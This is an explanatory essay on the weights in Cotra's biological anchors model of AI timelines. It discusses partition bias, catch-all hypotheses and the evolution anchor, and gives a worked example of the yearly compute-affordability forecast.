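Forecasters can avoid equal weights, but they may not entirely escape their pull. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split over whatever events the analyst has listed. They suggested that people start from an *ignorance prior*, which gives every listed event the same probability, and then fail to adjust it enough for what they know. A simple way to write this is

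judged probability = (1 − λ) × P + λ × (1/n),

where P is the probability that the person's knowledge supports, n is the number of events listed, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. The sampling theory leads to the same form, since normalising its inflated judgements leaves a mixture of the underlying probability and an equal share.

The wording of a question alone has a similar effect when it suggests how to divide the possibilities. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated some well-known experiments on this with 603 Americans. One group considered whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, and gave an average probability of 32 per cent. The other group considered whether next week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven, and gave an average of 27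 per cent. In another question, participants read part of a letter recommending a job candidate. Those whose question suggested two outcomes gave the candidate a 60 per cent chance of getting the job on average, against 48 per cent for those whose question suggested ten competing candidates.

Most of the effects were smaller than in the original experiments, and two disappeared. The wording made no clear difference to estimates of whether a particular share would rise the most out of 30, or to how many people chose to bet on it.

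These averages give a rough idea of λ. For the job candidate, the equal share fell by 40 points, from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, and the average answer fell by 12 points, so λ is about 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the hottest day and 0.04 for the share price. With λ at 0.3, listing the neural network family as three hypotheses out of six, instead of one out of four, would add 7.5 points to its judged probability.

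Cotra's weights limit how much this could have affected her. On a list of seven, including none of the above, the formula gives every hypothesis at least λ/7. She gave the lifetime anchor 5 per cent, so λ was at most 0.35. If she had treated the neural network family as one item on a list of five, the formula would have given it at least 57 per cent, compared with her 65. This assumes that the pull towards equal probabilities was equally strong for every hypothesis, but it suggests that the length of the list doesn't explain why she put most of her probability on neural networks.

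Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) offers one of several proposed remedies. It starts from a model like the one above and shows that differences between judgements remain useful despite the bias. Suppose a forecaster answers a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a given amount of computation would be enough, and λ is 0.3. Each answer is 0.7 times the supported probability plus 15 points. Subtracting one answer from the next removes the 15 points, so hypotheses in the middle of the list keep their correct sizes relative to each other. The surplus goes to the two ends of the list, with 15 points added to the hypothesis requiring the least computation and 15 to "none of the above". This supports Cotra's practice of judging cumulatively and subtracting, but a forecaster should be most suspicious of the weights at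 the extremes.

Analysts can also correct for bias after the survey. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, studied questionnaires that experts fill in online or in a workbook, with no interviewer present. Their model treats each answer as a blend of the expert's underlying probability, the influence of the partition, and two anchors from earlier answers. An analyst can estimate the strength of each bias and then remove it. This requires many answers, though, and Cotra's weights are seven numbers from one person.

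A forecaster working alone can use a simpler check: write the list in two or three ways, judge each version afresh, and see whether the totals for the same family agree. If they don't, the forecaster has to decide which list made them think more clearly, because no way of dividing up the possibilities is neutral. Unpacking a hypothesis can remind people of routes to it that they had overlooked, but it can also inflate the total. In *Medicine in words and numbers* (2007), participants judged the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a patient, using a list with a single "other" option or one that replaced it with specific diseases. The probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent with both lists, and the excess was larger with the longer one.

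### When hypotheses overlap

The formula also assumes that only one hypothesis can be true. But Cotra's six distributions overlap, so the same amount of computation can fit several of them.

This overlap does not cause double counting, because the mixture's total probability across all amounts of compute is still one. Similarly, the overlap between men's and women's heights does not prevent us from calculating how many people are taller than 1.7 metres.

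The weights on compute hypotheses can't be checked the way the height calculation can, where each person measured belongs to a known group. Two forecasters could therefore give the genome anchor very different weights and never find out who was closer.

They would also have little reason to care. Suppose 1e34 FLOP has a 60 per cent chance of being enough if the genome anchor is right and a 40 per cent chance if the medium-horizon hypothesis is. Moving 10 points of weight from one to the other changes the combined probability by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 2 points. Moving 10 points from the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor changes it by almost 10. When hypotheses overlap, what matters is mainly their total weight, which is why Hobbhahn could cut the genome anchor from 10 per cent to 1 with so little effect on the running totals.

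Overlap between hypotheses matters when a forecaster weights them equally. If two hypotheses predict nearly the same amount of compute, that amount gets two shares of the probability, even though stating a prediction in two ways doesn't make it more likely.

### What the weights mean in earthquake forecasting

Earthquake engineers have argued about this problem for years. To design a dam or a power station, they need the probability that the ground at the site will shake harder than a given level. Seismologists have rival models of where earthquakes start and of how the shaking weakens with distance. A *logic tree* has a fork for each choice between models, and the analyst gives the branches at each fork weights that add up to one. A path through branches with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 has a combined weight of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The analyst calculates the hazard along every path and takes the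 weighted average, so the final estimate is a mixture like Cotra's.

Bommer and Scherbaum warned that many of the pitfalls in setting up a logic tree come from the requirement that its branches be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. It is questionable whether branches meet this requirement in practice.

Scherbaum and Nicolas Kühn took the argument further in a 2011 paper subtitled *Summing Up to One Is Not Enough*. They objected to the habit of scoring each model for quality and then normalising the scores. Dividing the scores by their total does not turn them into probabilities, even if each score is a sound opinion about its model. Scherbaum and Kühn also showed that the more models an analyst scores this way, the less the scores affect the hazard estimate.

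If two models both score 5 out of 10, each gets half the weight, and raising one score to 10 increases that model's share by 17 percentage points. If 20 models all score 5, doubling one model's score increases its share from 5 per cent to 9.5. The estimate barely moves, and the analyst may conclude that it is robust when the method has just given each opinion very little weight. Scherbaum and Kühn wanted analysts to treat weights as probabilities from the start, and suggested that assigning them one after another could make them more consistent. Cotra did something close to this when she set the totals for the two hypotheses that required the most compute before dividing the remaining probability among the others.

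Her list is short enough that the weights still matter. Doubling one of six equal weights raises that hypothesis from 17 to 29 per cent. But the warning applies to anyone who fills in the spreadsheet by rating each hypothesis for plausibility. Someone who rates the evolution anchor 3 out of 10 and the medium horizon 6 may mean only that the argument for the medium horizon is somewhat better, but the spreadsheet will make it exactly twice as probable.

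Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, defended treating the weights as probabilities, with each weight being the probability that a model is better than the others considered. The axioms of probability cause difficulty only if a branch represents the claim that a model is true, and Musson argued that models are never true, though some are better than others. Under Musson's interpretation, the branches are mutually exclusive because only one model can be the best, and exhaustive because one of the listed models has to be.

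This answer is attractive for Cotra's hypotheses because nobody believes that any of her six distributions is exactly right, but it only partly fits the spreadsheet. The best hypothesis on a list can still be badly wrong. If the true requirement were 1e50 FLOP, the evolution anchor would be the best of the six but still nine OOM too low. Because a list always has a best member, Musson's reading leaves no room for *q*, which Cotra needs for cases like this one.

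Each of her weights therefore has to be the probability that a hypothesis describes the compute requirement well enough not to badly mislead a forecaster who relies on its distribution. This claim is stronger than "best of the six" but weaker than "true". How strict to be is a matter of judgement, and a stricter standard moves probability from the six hypotheses to "none of the above".

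## How much probability should go to none of the hypotheses?

Cotra put 10 per cent on "none of the above" and thought 25 per cent was defensible. She could not see how anyone would defend 50 per cent or more, but said she might be missing some arguments.

### The case for a low figure

By 2020, models could already do some of what animals had evolved to do, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, after training that used vastly less computation than evolution. If our ancestors together performed 3e24 FLOP per second, the figure Cotra used for this comparison, AlphaStar's whole training run used as much computation as about a thirtieth of a second of evolution. A method no more efficient than natural selection should have produced something like the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like, but AlphaStar could play a complicated strategy game.

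This is good evidence that training beats evolution at particular skills, but weaker evidence about learning new skills quickly. Models in 2020 had not clearly shown that ability, and TAI might require it.

Cotra also thought that natural selection wasted a lot of computation. Animal populations grew to the size their habitats could support, which was probably far larger than evolving intelligence required. Selection is also noisy, because an animal with a slightly better brain can still die young through bad luck. Designers could build artificial environments that test directly for the behaviour they want.

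Cotra's remaining argument was the size of the evolution anchor, which is 18 OOM above AlphaStar. That much compute could train a model more than eight OOM larger than those of 2020, on far more data than current trends suggest it would need. Cotra doubted that even experts could be confident such a run would fail, since most had never considered one. But the same ignorance is a reason not to be confident that it would succeed. The argument counts against putting 50 per cent or more on "none of the above", but the case for going as low as 10 per cent has to come from her other two arguments.

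Cotra's weights imply at least a 15 per cent chance that 1e41 FLOP would be too little. "None of the above" contributes 10 per cent, and the evolution hypothesis contributes another 5, because it also has a weight of 10 per cent and its median is about 1e41 FLOP. A reader who thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, and who keeps Cotra's other weights, would therefore enter about 5 per cent for "none of the above" in the spreadsheet.

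### What the figure does in the model

Cotra's chart includes a placeholder, which she called a "dummy distribution", only because her plotting software scales every chart to a total of one. Without it, the six hypotheses would have appeared to share 100 per cent of the probability. In her forecast, she treated the remaining 10 per cent as the probability of no TAI this century, an assumption she called somewhat conservative.

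The filled-in spreadsheet does not quite match this. In it, the none-of-the-above probability is 10 per cent in 2025 and 3 per cent in 2100. A constant 10 per cent would cap the forecast at 90 per cent, but with the lower figure it can reach 97 per cent by the end of the century.

The most likely explanation is in a passage from Cotra's report that Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Besides steady improvements in algorithms, Cotra considered a chance of "breakthrough" progress that would take training a transformative model from practically impossible to broadly feasible. On this reading, 7 of the 10 points cover cases in which the algorithms of 2020 would have been hopeless but somebody finds much better ones by 2100. The assumption of no TAI then applies only to the probability that remains in each year.

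The fall in the none-of-the-above probability has little effect on the estimates for earlier dates. Hadshar gives Cotra's best-guess probabilities that the necessary computation will be affordable as about 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. If the none-of-the-above probability falls evenly over the period and scales all six hypotheses in proportion, keeping it at 10 per cent instead would lower the 2050 figure by about 1 percentage point and the 2100 figure by about 6.

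The "none of the hypotheses" cell covers only compute requirements higher than those in the listed hypotheses, so raising its probability always makes the forecast later. Someone who distrusts the whole list but doesn't know whether its estimates are too high or too low cannot use this cell to express that doubt.

Cotra treated the two ends of the range differently because companies' failure to produce TAI was evidence against low-compute methods, whereas nobody had tried anything close to 1e41 FLOP. An unforeseen low-compute method would also count towards the lifetime anchor if it needed about that much compute. But that anchor's 5 per cent then has to cover every unknown low-compute method as well as the comparison with a child's brain, and most of her reasons for keeping the probability low were objections to the comparison. The forecast dates did turn out too late, but the retrospective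 on Astral Codex Ten attributes this mainly to algorithmic progress. A second catch-all at the low end would therefore have improved the dates without correcting the main cause of the error.

### Does evolution set an upper bound?

Some readers rely on the evolution anchor more than its 10 per cent weight suggests, because they use it as a ceiling on the compute requirement. The title of Karnofsky's essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* describes the whole method this way. The requirement is the minimum across methods, so a single method that works sets a ceiling. If rerunning evolution would produce a transformative model with 1e41 FLOP, the requirement cannot be higher, however badly neural networks do.

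Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that 1e41 FLOP would not be enough to rerun evolution. Cotra counted the computation in animals' neurons, but neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so the simulation also has to compute the animal's surroundings. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network, and a simulation of evolution might have to keep track of a whole planet.

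Sempere did not know how detailed this world would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5e11 FLOP per second, and a £1.2 billion supercomputer for modelling the atmosphere performs about 6e16. Both are far below the 1e25 FLOP per second that Cotra allowed for neurons, so the objection matters only if the simulation needs much finer detail than an atmospheric model provides.

One reader replied by estimating how much compute the environment would need. An allowance of 4e24 FLOP per second would be too small to change the total noticeably. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5e14 square metres, it would give each 10-by-10-metre square about 1e12 FLOP per second, roughly the power of a good graphics card. That might be enough for large animals, but Cotra's typical ancestor was a worm, and there were 1e21 of them. Giving each worm 1e11 FLOP per second for its surroundings would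 take 1e32 FLOP per second in total, which would raise the anchor by 7 OOM to 1e48 FLOP.

Other readers pointed out that systems of cells without neurons, such as the immune system, also solve difficult problems, and that evolution may have been lucky. Anyone who asks how long intelligence took to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so a typical rerun might take longer than ours did or fail altogether. On the other hand, designers would not have to copy the Earth. Cotra expected environments to need little computation, since supplying text and images takes almost none and a game engine uses about as much as the model playing the game. This assumption is reasonable for the training methods of 2020 but less convincing for a rerun of evolution.

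In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to develop Sempere's objection but made little progress. They then tried a different check, estimating how much computation the solar energy received by the Earth could have powered. An earlier version by Erdil used the theoretical minimum energy for a computation. Ahuja and Schmidt instead assumed that living things compute no more efficiently than a human brain, which gives a ceiling of 6e40 FLOP. Using the efficiency of a whole human body lowers the ceiling to 2e40. Both ceilings are slightly below Cotra's 1e41.

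These ceilings support her estimate of how much computing animals did, but they don't address Sempere's objection, because simulating a wave or a gust of wind can take far more operations than a brain could perform with the energy in that wave or gust.

A forecaster who fully accepts the objection should set the evolution anchor's weight to zero in the spreadsheet and move its 10 points to "none of the above", raising that entry to 20 per cent. The running total at the long horizon then stays at 80, and the forecast hardly changes before the last decades of the century, because nobody could afford an evolution-sized run before then.

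The objection matters more to someone who starts from the ceiling and works down. If they spread 90 per cent of their probability evenly over the 18 OOM between AlphaStar and a ceiling of 1e41, each OOM gets 5 per cent. If the ceiling is 1e48, the same 90 per cent covers 25 OOM and each gets 3.6 per cent, including the ones that developers will reach soonest.

### Learning about a hypothesis nobody has stated

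Philosophers of science call "none of the above" a *catch-all hypothesis*, an idea Abner Shimony introduced in 1970. He thought scientists reason about the hypotheses somebody has seriously proposed. The catch-all is the claim that all of these are false.

Bayes' theorem is hard to apply to it, because a catch-all makes no definite prediction. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent, and the listed hypotheses together gave the new evidence a probability of 0.2. If the catch-all gave it probability *c*, the new probability of the catch-all is

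0.1 × c / (0.1 × c + 0.9 × 0.2).

This comes to 3 per cent if *c* is 0.05, 10 per cent if it is 0.2 and 31 per cent if it is 0.8. Nobody can say which value of *c* is right without knowing what the unlisted hypotheses are.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, accept this and describe the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. In the example, letting *c* take any value from 0 to 1 gives the catch-all a probability anywhere from 0 to 36 per cent. The ratios between the listed hypotheses still follow from the evidence. A newly proposed theory takes part of the catch-all's probability and leaves the ratios between the old hypotheses unchanged.

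Ordinary Bayesian reasoning guarantees that a forecaster who starts with the true hypothesis on the list will end up making the same predictions as that hypothesis. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their scheme loses this guarantee, because people can keep inventing hypotheses to fit what has already happened. The proposed repair treats a new hypothesis as having predicted past data exactly as well as the forecaster did at the time, so it gets no credit for fitting old evidence.

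A more ambitious solution is to include every possible hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each a prior of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A theory that writes the known data into its program gets a low prior because the program is long. But no general procedure can calculate K, so a forecaster can't use this method to assign actual probabilities. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) argues that nobody could list all the models in advance, because researchers push a model until it fails and then build one that nobody had anticipated. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* argues that the class of all conceivable theories is undefined, and so any theory's probability within it is undefined too.

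Cotra's catch-all avoids the last difficulty because it is a claim about a quantity. Whether the compute requirement is above the range of her list doesn't depend on what theories people invent. She also gave the catch-all one firm prediction, that TAI will not arrive this century, but it makes no specific predictions about progress toward TAI, such as how soon a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

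In her version, "none of the above" also cannot supply the probability for every new hypothesis. If someone proposes that TAI needs 1e46 FLOP, they can take 4 of the 10 percentage points from "none of the above" and leave the other probabilities unchanged. But if they propose that TAI needs 1e25 FLOP using some new method, "none of the above" does not cover that amount, so the points have to come from the six hypotheses.

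### Do people leave too little for what is missing?

A *fault tree* is an engineering diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of cause and often a last branch for "all other problems". In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judged trees with four to eight branches for a car that fails to start. If a branch is left out, its causes still exist, so all of its probability should move to "all other problems".

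People were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out. *Fault Trees* also found that a cause seemed more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one, which is the same partition dependence that affects the neural network hypotheses. Adding detail to the branches had only small effects.

A later experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), again found that people gave too little probability to "all other problems" when branches were removed from the tree, and tested three explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belonged to, or trust that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. The researchers varied how credible the tree's source seemed, and separately had people list causes and sort them into branches. Failure to think of the causes was widespread, and uncertainty about the branches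 sometimes added to the problem.

The same test works on Cotra's list. If she had never thought of the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses, their 25 percentage points should have gone to "none of the above", raising it from 10 to 35 per cent. The experiments suggest that most people looking at the shorter list would have given it much less. Nobody can calculate how much is missing from her actual list. But she judged the evolution-sized run first, which gave her some protection against setting "none of the above" too low, because it was not simply what remained after she had weighed the more vivid possibilities.

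Another safeguard is to list specific ways the hypotheses could all be too low before choosing a probability for "none of them". Training might keep getting stuck on mediocre models, the brain might compute far more than 1e15 FLOP per second, or evolution might have been very lucky. Listing these possibilities can also push the probability too high, as the longer list of diagnoses did for patients.

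### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered what to do when an argument assigns something a very low probability but the argument itself may be wrong. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

"Probing the Improbable" is about disasters, such as the possibility that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is one in 10,000 if it is. The probability that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in ten million, a hundred times the argument's own figure.

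For the compute forecast, let X be the claim that the requirement is above the whole list, and let A be the claim that Cotra's arguments against this are sound. Suppose X has a probability of 3 per cent if they are sound and 40 per cent if they are not, and a reader is 80 per cent confident in them. Then

P(X) = 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.024 + 0.080 = 0.104,

which is close to Cotra's figure, and most of it comes from the chance that the arguments fail. Other inputs give other answers.

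| Confidence in the arguments | X has 20% if they fail | X has 40% if they fail | X has 80% if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 80% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 60% | 10% | 18% | 34% |

To reach 50 per cent, a reader would have to put less than 40 per cent on the arguments being sound and think that X is 80 per cent likely if they fail. This somewhat supports Cotra's view that 50 per cent is hard to defend. But the calculation should start from a probability that assumes the arguments are sound. Cotra's 10 per cent probably already includes some doubt about her own reasoning, so using it in place of the 3 per cent would count that doubt twice.

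The formula can also measure doubt about the whole model. Hadshar reports that putting the forecasts of a tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, into Cotra's model gives about a 35 per cent chance of TAI by 2070. This calculation kept Cotra's values for the other inputs, including the compute requirement. When a survey asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75 per cent. To be consistent with both figures, they could give the model at most an 11 per cent chance of being right, and only that much if they thought TAI was impossible when the model was wrong. The survey defined TAI as growth of more than 15 per cent in the world economy in one year, which differs slightly from Cotra's definition. On a separate question about artificial general intelligence, which also counted cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, their median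 answer for 2070 was 13 per cent. The same calculation with that answer raises the maximum chance that the model is right to 37 per cent.

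## How do the weights produce a probability for each year?

A weight is the probability of a hypothesis and isn't tied to any year. To get a probability for each year from 2025 to 2100, Cotra estimated how much computation an AI project could afford that year, then worked out how likely that amount was to be enough for transformative AI.

This produces a running total across years, which is easy to confuse with the running total across hypotheses. The total across hypotheses is the probability that a given hypothesis or one requiring less compute is correct, which Cotra put at 65 per cent for the medium horizon. The total across years is the probability that the necessary training run will be affordable by a given year, which she put at about 46 per cent for 2050.

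In the worked example below, the probability of TAI is 45 per cent when developers can afford 3e34 FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon hypothesis. This is lower than the 65 per cent someone might expect, because half of the medium-horizon distribution lies above that amount, and so do parts of the genome and short-horizon distributions.

### The yearly formula

The computation that a project can afford in year *t* is the money it will spend on one training run multiplied by the computation a dollar buys:

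C(t) = S(t) × E(t),

where S is spending in dollars and E is FLOP per dollar. The probability for the year is then

P(t) = p₁ × F₁(C(t) × A₁(t)) + … + p₆ × F₆(C(t) × A₆(t)).

Here p₁ is the probability of the first hypothesis after normalisation. F₁(x) is the probability that x FLOP would have been enough with 2020 algorithms if that hypothesis is right. A₁(t) is the factor, up to a fixed limit, by which better algorithms have reduced the hypothesis's compute requirement by year *t*. Reducing the requirement tenfold has the same effect as giving the developer ten times the compute, so the formula multiplies C by A instead of shifting the distribution towards lower values.

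The formula applies the law of total probability again, with "the affordable computation is enough" as the event. P(t) is cumulative, so the probability that the run first becomes affordable in a particular year is that year's P(t) minus the previous year's.

Cotra set **spending** at $1 billion for the most expensive run of 2025. For later years she considered what a company would pay if it expected to get a transformative model. In passages that Hadshar quotes, she reasons that one project could spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040, because Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019 and a company might borrow another 10 to 50 per cent of its market value. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take part of the money, leaving about $100 billion for the final run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling roughly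 every two years. She capped spending at 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest national economy, after looking at the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 per cent of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6 per cent over its four peak years.

Cotra assumed that the **price of computation** would halve every 2.5 years, slower than the one to two years of the Moore's law era but faster than the three to four years she saw between 2008 and 2018. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on hardware and AI forecasts, lists the improvements she expected over about 20 years: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and 2 each from spreading research costs over more years, spreading sale prices over more years, and economies of scale. These multiply to 144, while halving every 2.5 years for 20 years gives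 256, so the list accounts for most of the forecast. She also expected some help from unforeseen improvements and new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing.

For **algorithmic progress**, the input she had spent the least time on, she relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but had no transformative model whose training computation they could try to reduce.

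### A worked example

The blank template starts with $1 billion of spending and 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025:

1e9 dollars × 4e17 FLOP per dollar = 4e26 FLOP.

Spending doubles every 2 years and the price of computation halves every 2.5. In the five years to 2030, spending therefore grows by a factor of 2^2.5, or 5.7, and FLOP per dollar by 2^2, or 4. Affordable computation is then

4e26 × 5.7 × 4 ≈ 9e27 FLOP.

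Repeating this calculation for later years requires the template's ceilings, which cap spending at 1 per cent of GDP and FLOP per dollar at 1e24. The table uses an assumed US GDP of $21 trillion in 2020, growing by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 FLOP |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6e18 | 9e27 FLOP |
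| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6e19 | 5e30 FLOP |
| 2050 | $510 billion (at ceiling) | 4.1e20 | 2e32 FLOP |
| 2100 | $2.2 trillion (at ceiling) | 1e24 (at ceiling) | 2e36 FLOP |

According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra's spreadsheet models all three trends as logistic curves, which rise almost exponentially at first and then level off gradually. In the simple version here, each trend grows at its full rate until it hits a ceiling, so the results run slightly ahead of hers.

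The template then accounts for algorithmic progress by halving every hypothesis's compute requirement every two years. By 2030 that is 2.5 halvings, which reduce each requirement by a factor of 5.7, so 9e27 FLOP in 2030 is equivalent to about 5e28 FLOP before the halvings.

Finally, each hypothesis needs a distribution. Cotra's distributions have complicated shapes, so this example uses simpler ones that can be worked out by hand. Each is spread evenly, in OOM, from 4 OOM below the median in Cotra's text (1e28 for the lifetime anchor) to 4 OOM above it. The chance that a given amount of compute is enough therefore rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across those 8 OOM.

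For the lifetime anchor, the line starts at 1e24. The 2030 figure of 5e28 is 4.7 OOM above that, and 4.7/8 is 0.59. For the short horizon, the line starts at 1e27, and 1.7/8 is 0.21. The other four distributions start above 5e28, so they contribute nothing yet. With Cotra's weights, the probability for 2030 is

0.05 × 0.59 + 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.030 + 0.042 ≈ 7 per cent.

The next table does the same for later years, using the limits on algorithmic progress explained below. The none-of-the-above probability stays at 10 per cent throughout.

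| Hypothesis | Weight | Enough in 2030 | Enough in 2040 | Enough in 2050 | Enough in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 0.59 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 0 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Probability for the year | | 7% | 33% | 53% | 82% |

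Each hypothesis's weight affects the forecast more in some years than in others. In 2030, the whole probability comes from the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, which together have a quarter of the weight. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from the evolution hypothesis to the lifetime hypothesis would nearly double the 2030 figure, from 7 to 13 per cent, and would raise the 2100 figure by about 5 points. The medium-horizon hypothesis adds nothing in 2030 but contributes more than any other by the end of the century.

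### Limits on progress, and why the curve flattens

The spreadsheet limits how far algorithmic progress can reduce each hypothesis's compute requirement by 2100. In the filled-in copy, the limits are 2 orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, 3 for the genome and medium-horizon hypotheses, 4 for the long-horizon hypothesis, and 5 for the evolution hypothesis. The blank template sets these cells to zero, so users have to supply their own limits.

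The limits rise with the requirement because Cotra thought that a hypothesis with a low requirement left less room for improvement. If the lifetime anchor is right, the algorithms of 2020 can already train a transformative model with about as much compute as a child uses to learn, give or take a few OOM, and further savings should be hard to find. If the evolution anchor is right, those algorithms are extremely wasteful, and researchers could find much better ones. In the example, this narrows the gap between the lifetime and evolution medians from 13 OOM at the start to 10 once both have reached their limits.

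A separate row lets users move any hypothesis up or down by a chosen number of OOM in 2025. They might do this to include algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025, or because they disagree with Cotra about where to centre the hypothesis. Both copies have zeros in this row.

At first, spending, prices and algorithms together add about 0.42 OOM a year in the example. The sources of growth then run out one after another:

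- 2038: the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses reach their 2-OOM limit.
- 2042: spending reaches 1 per cent of GDP and can then grow only as fast as the economy.
- 2045: the genome and medium-horizon hypotheses reach their limit.
- 2052 and 2058: the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses reach theirs.
- 2078: FLOP per dollar reaches its ceiling.

After 2078, only economic growth still increases the available compute. At 3 per cent a year, it adds less than 0.3 OOM by 2100, compared with more than 6 OOM from all sources between 2025 and 2040. The curve also flattens because little probability remains to be added. The hypotheses requiring less compute are already fully counted by then, and the probability assigned to "none of the above" is never counted.

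Removing the limits on algorithmic progress would raise the example's probability for 2050 from 53 to 58 per cent and for 2100 from 82 to 90 per cent, the most the weights allow. Faster progress with the limits in place would raise the probabilities for early years but leave 2100 unchanged, because every hypothesis reaches its limit decades before then. A reader who expects rapid progress in algorithms therefore has to change the limits as well as the halving times.

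Long-run growth in hardware is just as debatable. A chip-industry reader of Cotra's draft pointed out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, one factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080. Another reader replied that more expensive factories also make more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. Cotra thought her price forecast was most reliable up to about 2040 and much less certain after that.

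### What the model gave in 2020

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gave about an 8 per cent chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030 and 78 per cent by 2100. Epoch AI lists the model's figure for 2050 as 47 per cent, and Hadshar lists it as 46. The probability passed 10 per cent in 2031 and 50 per cent in 2052. Cotra rounded this median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

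The stand-in distributions gave 7, 53 and 82 per cent for the same three years. Her 2050 figure is lower partly because most of her halving times for algorithms are longer than the template's two years, and partly because her curves slow down earlier.

The increase in the model's cumulative probability from one year to the next is the probability that the threshold is crossed during that year. This increase is about 2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and about 0.6 points a year over the following 50 years.

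Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* puts the results side by side.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The conservative median was 2090. In relative terms, the range is much wider in 2036 than in 2100, because the 2036 forecast still depends on how quickly developers move through the lower part of the distribution.

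These figures are probabilities that the computation is affordable, not that TAI has been developed. Epoch AI reports that Cotra thought the model overestimated the chance of TAI in the near term, since regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could delay it. She also reportedly thought it underestimated the chance in the long term, since researchers would probably find routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

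### The same weights with superforecasters' inputs

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Three of the questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model: the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training image classifiers. Hadshar and the Institute entered the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and kept her weights and distributions.

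| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 in 2020, revised to 3.8e18 in 2022 | 7e17 (for 2024) |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million (for 2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
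| Probability by 2030 | about 8% | about 3% |
| Probability by 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |
| Probability by 2100 | about 78% | about 60% |

The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090, even though the weights stayed the same. Hadshar also tried the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs, which gave a 32 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2050, still below Cotra's best guess. Their most conservative inputs gave 7 per cent.

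Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending made the most difference, followed by the halving time of prices. Under the simple exponentials from the worked example, the superforecasters' inputs imply that a developer will spend about $280 million on its largest run by 2050, compared with $510 billion at the template's ceiling. This is a gap of 3.3 OOM. Slower price declines add another 0.9 OOM, so the developer can afford about 1e28 FLOP in 2050 instead of 2e32.

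The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this could make up only a small part of the difference because of the limits on each hypothesis. Their forecast also came from a question about image classifiers up to 2030, which is weak evidence about a transformative model in 2100. Hadshar lengthened the halving time to allow for this, and the results did not change significantly.

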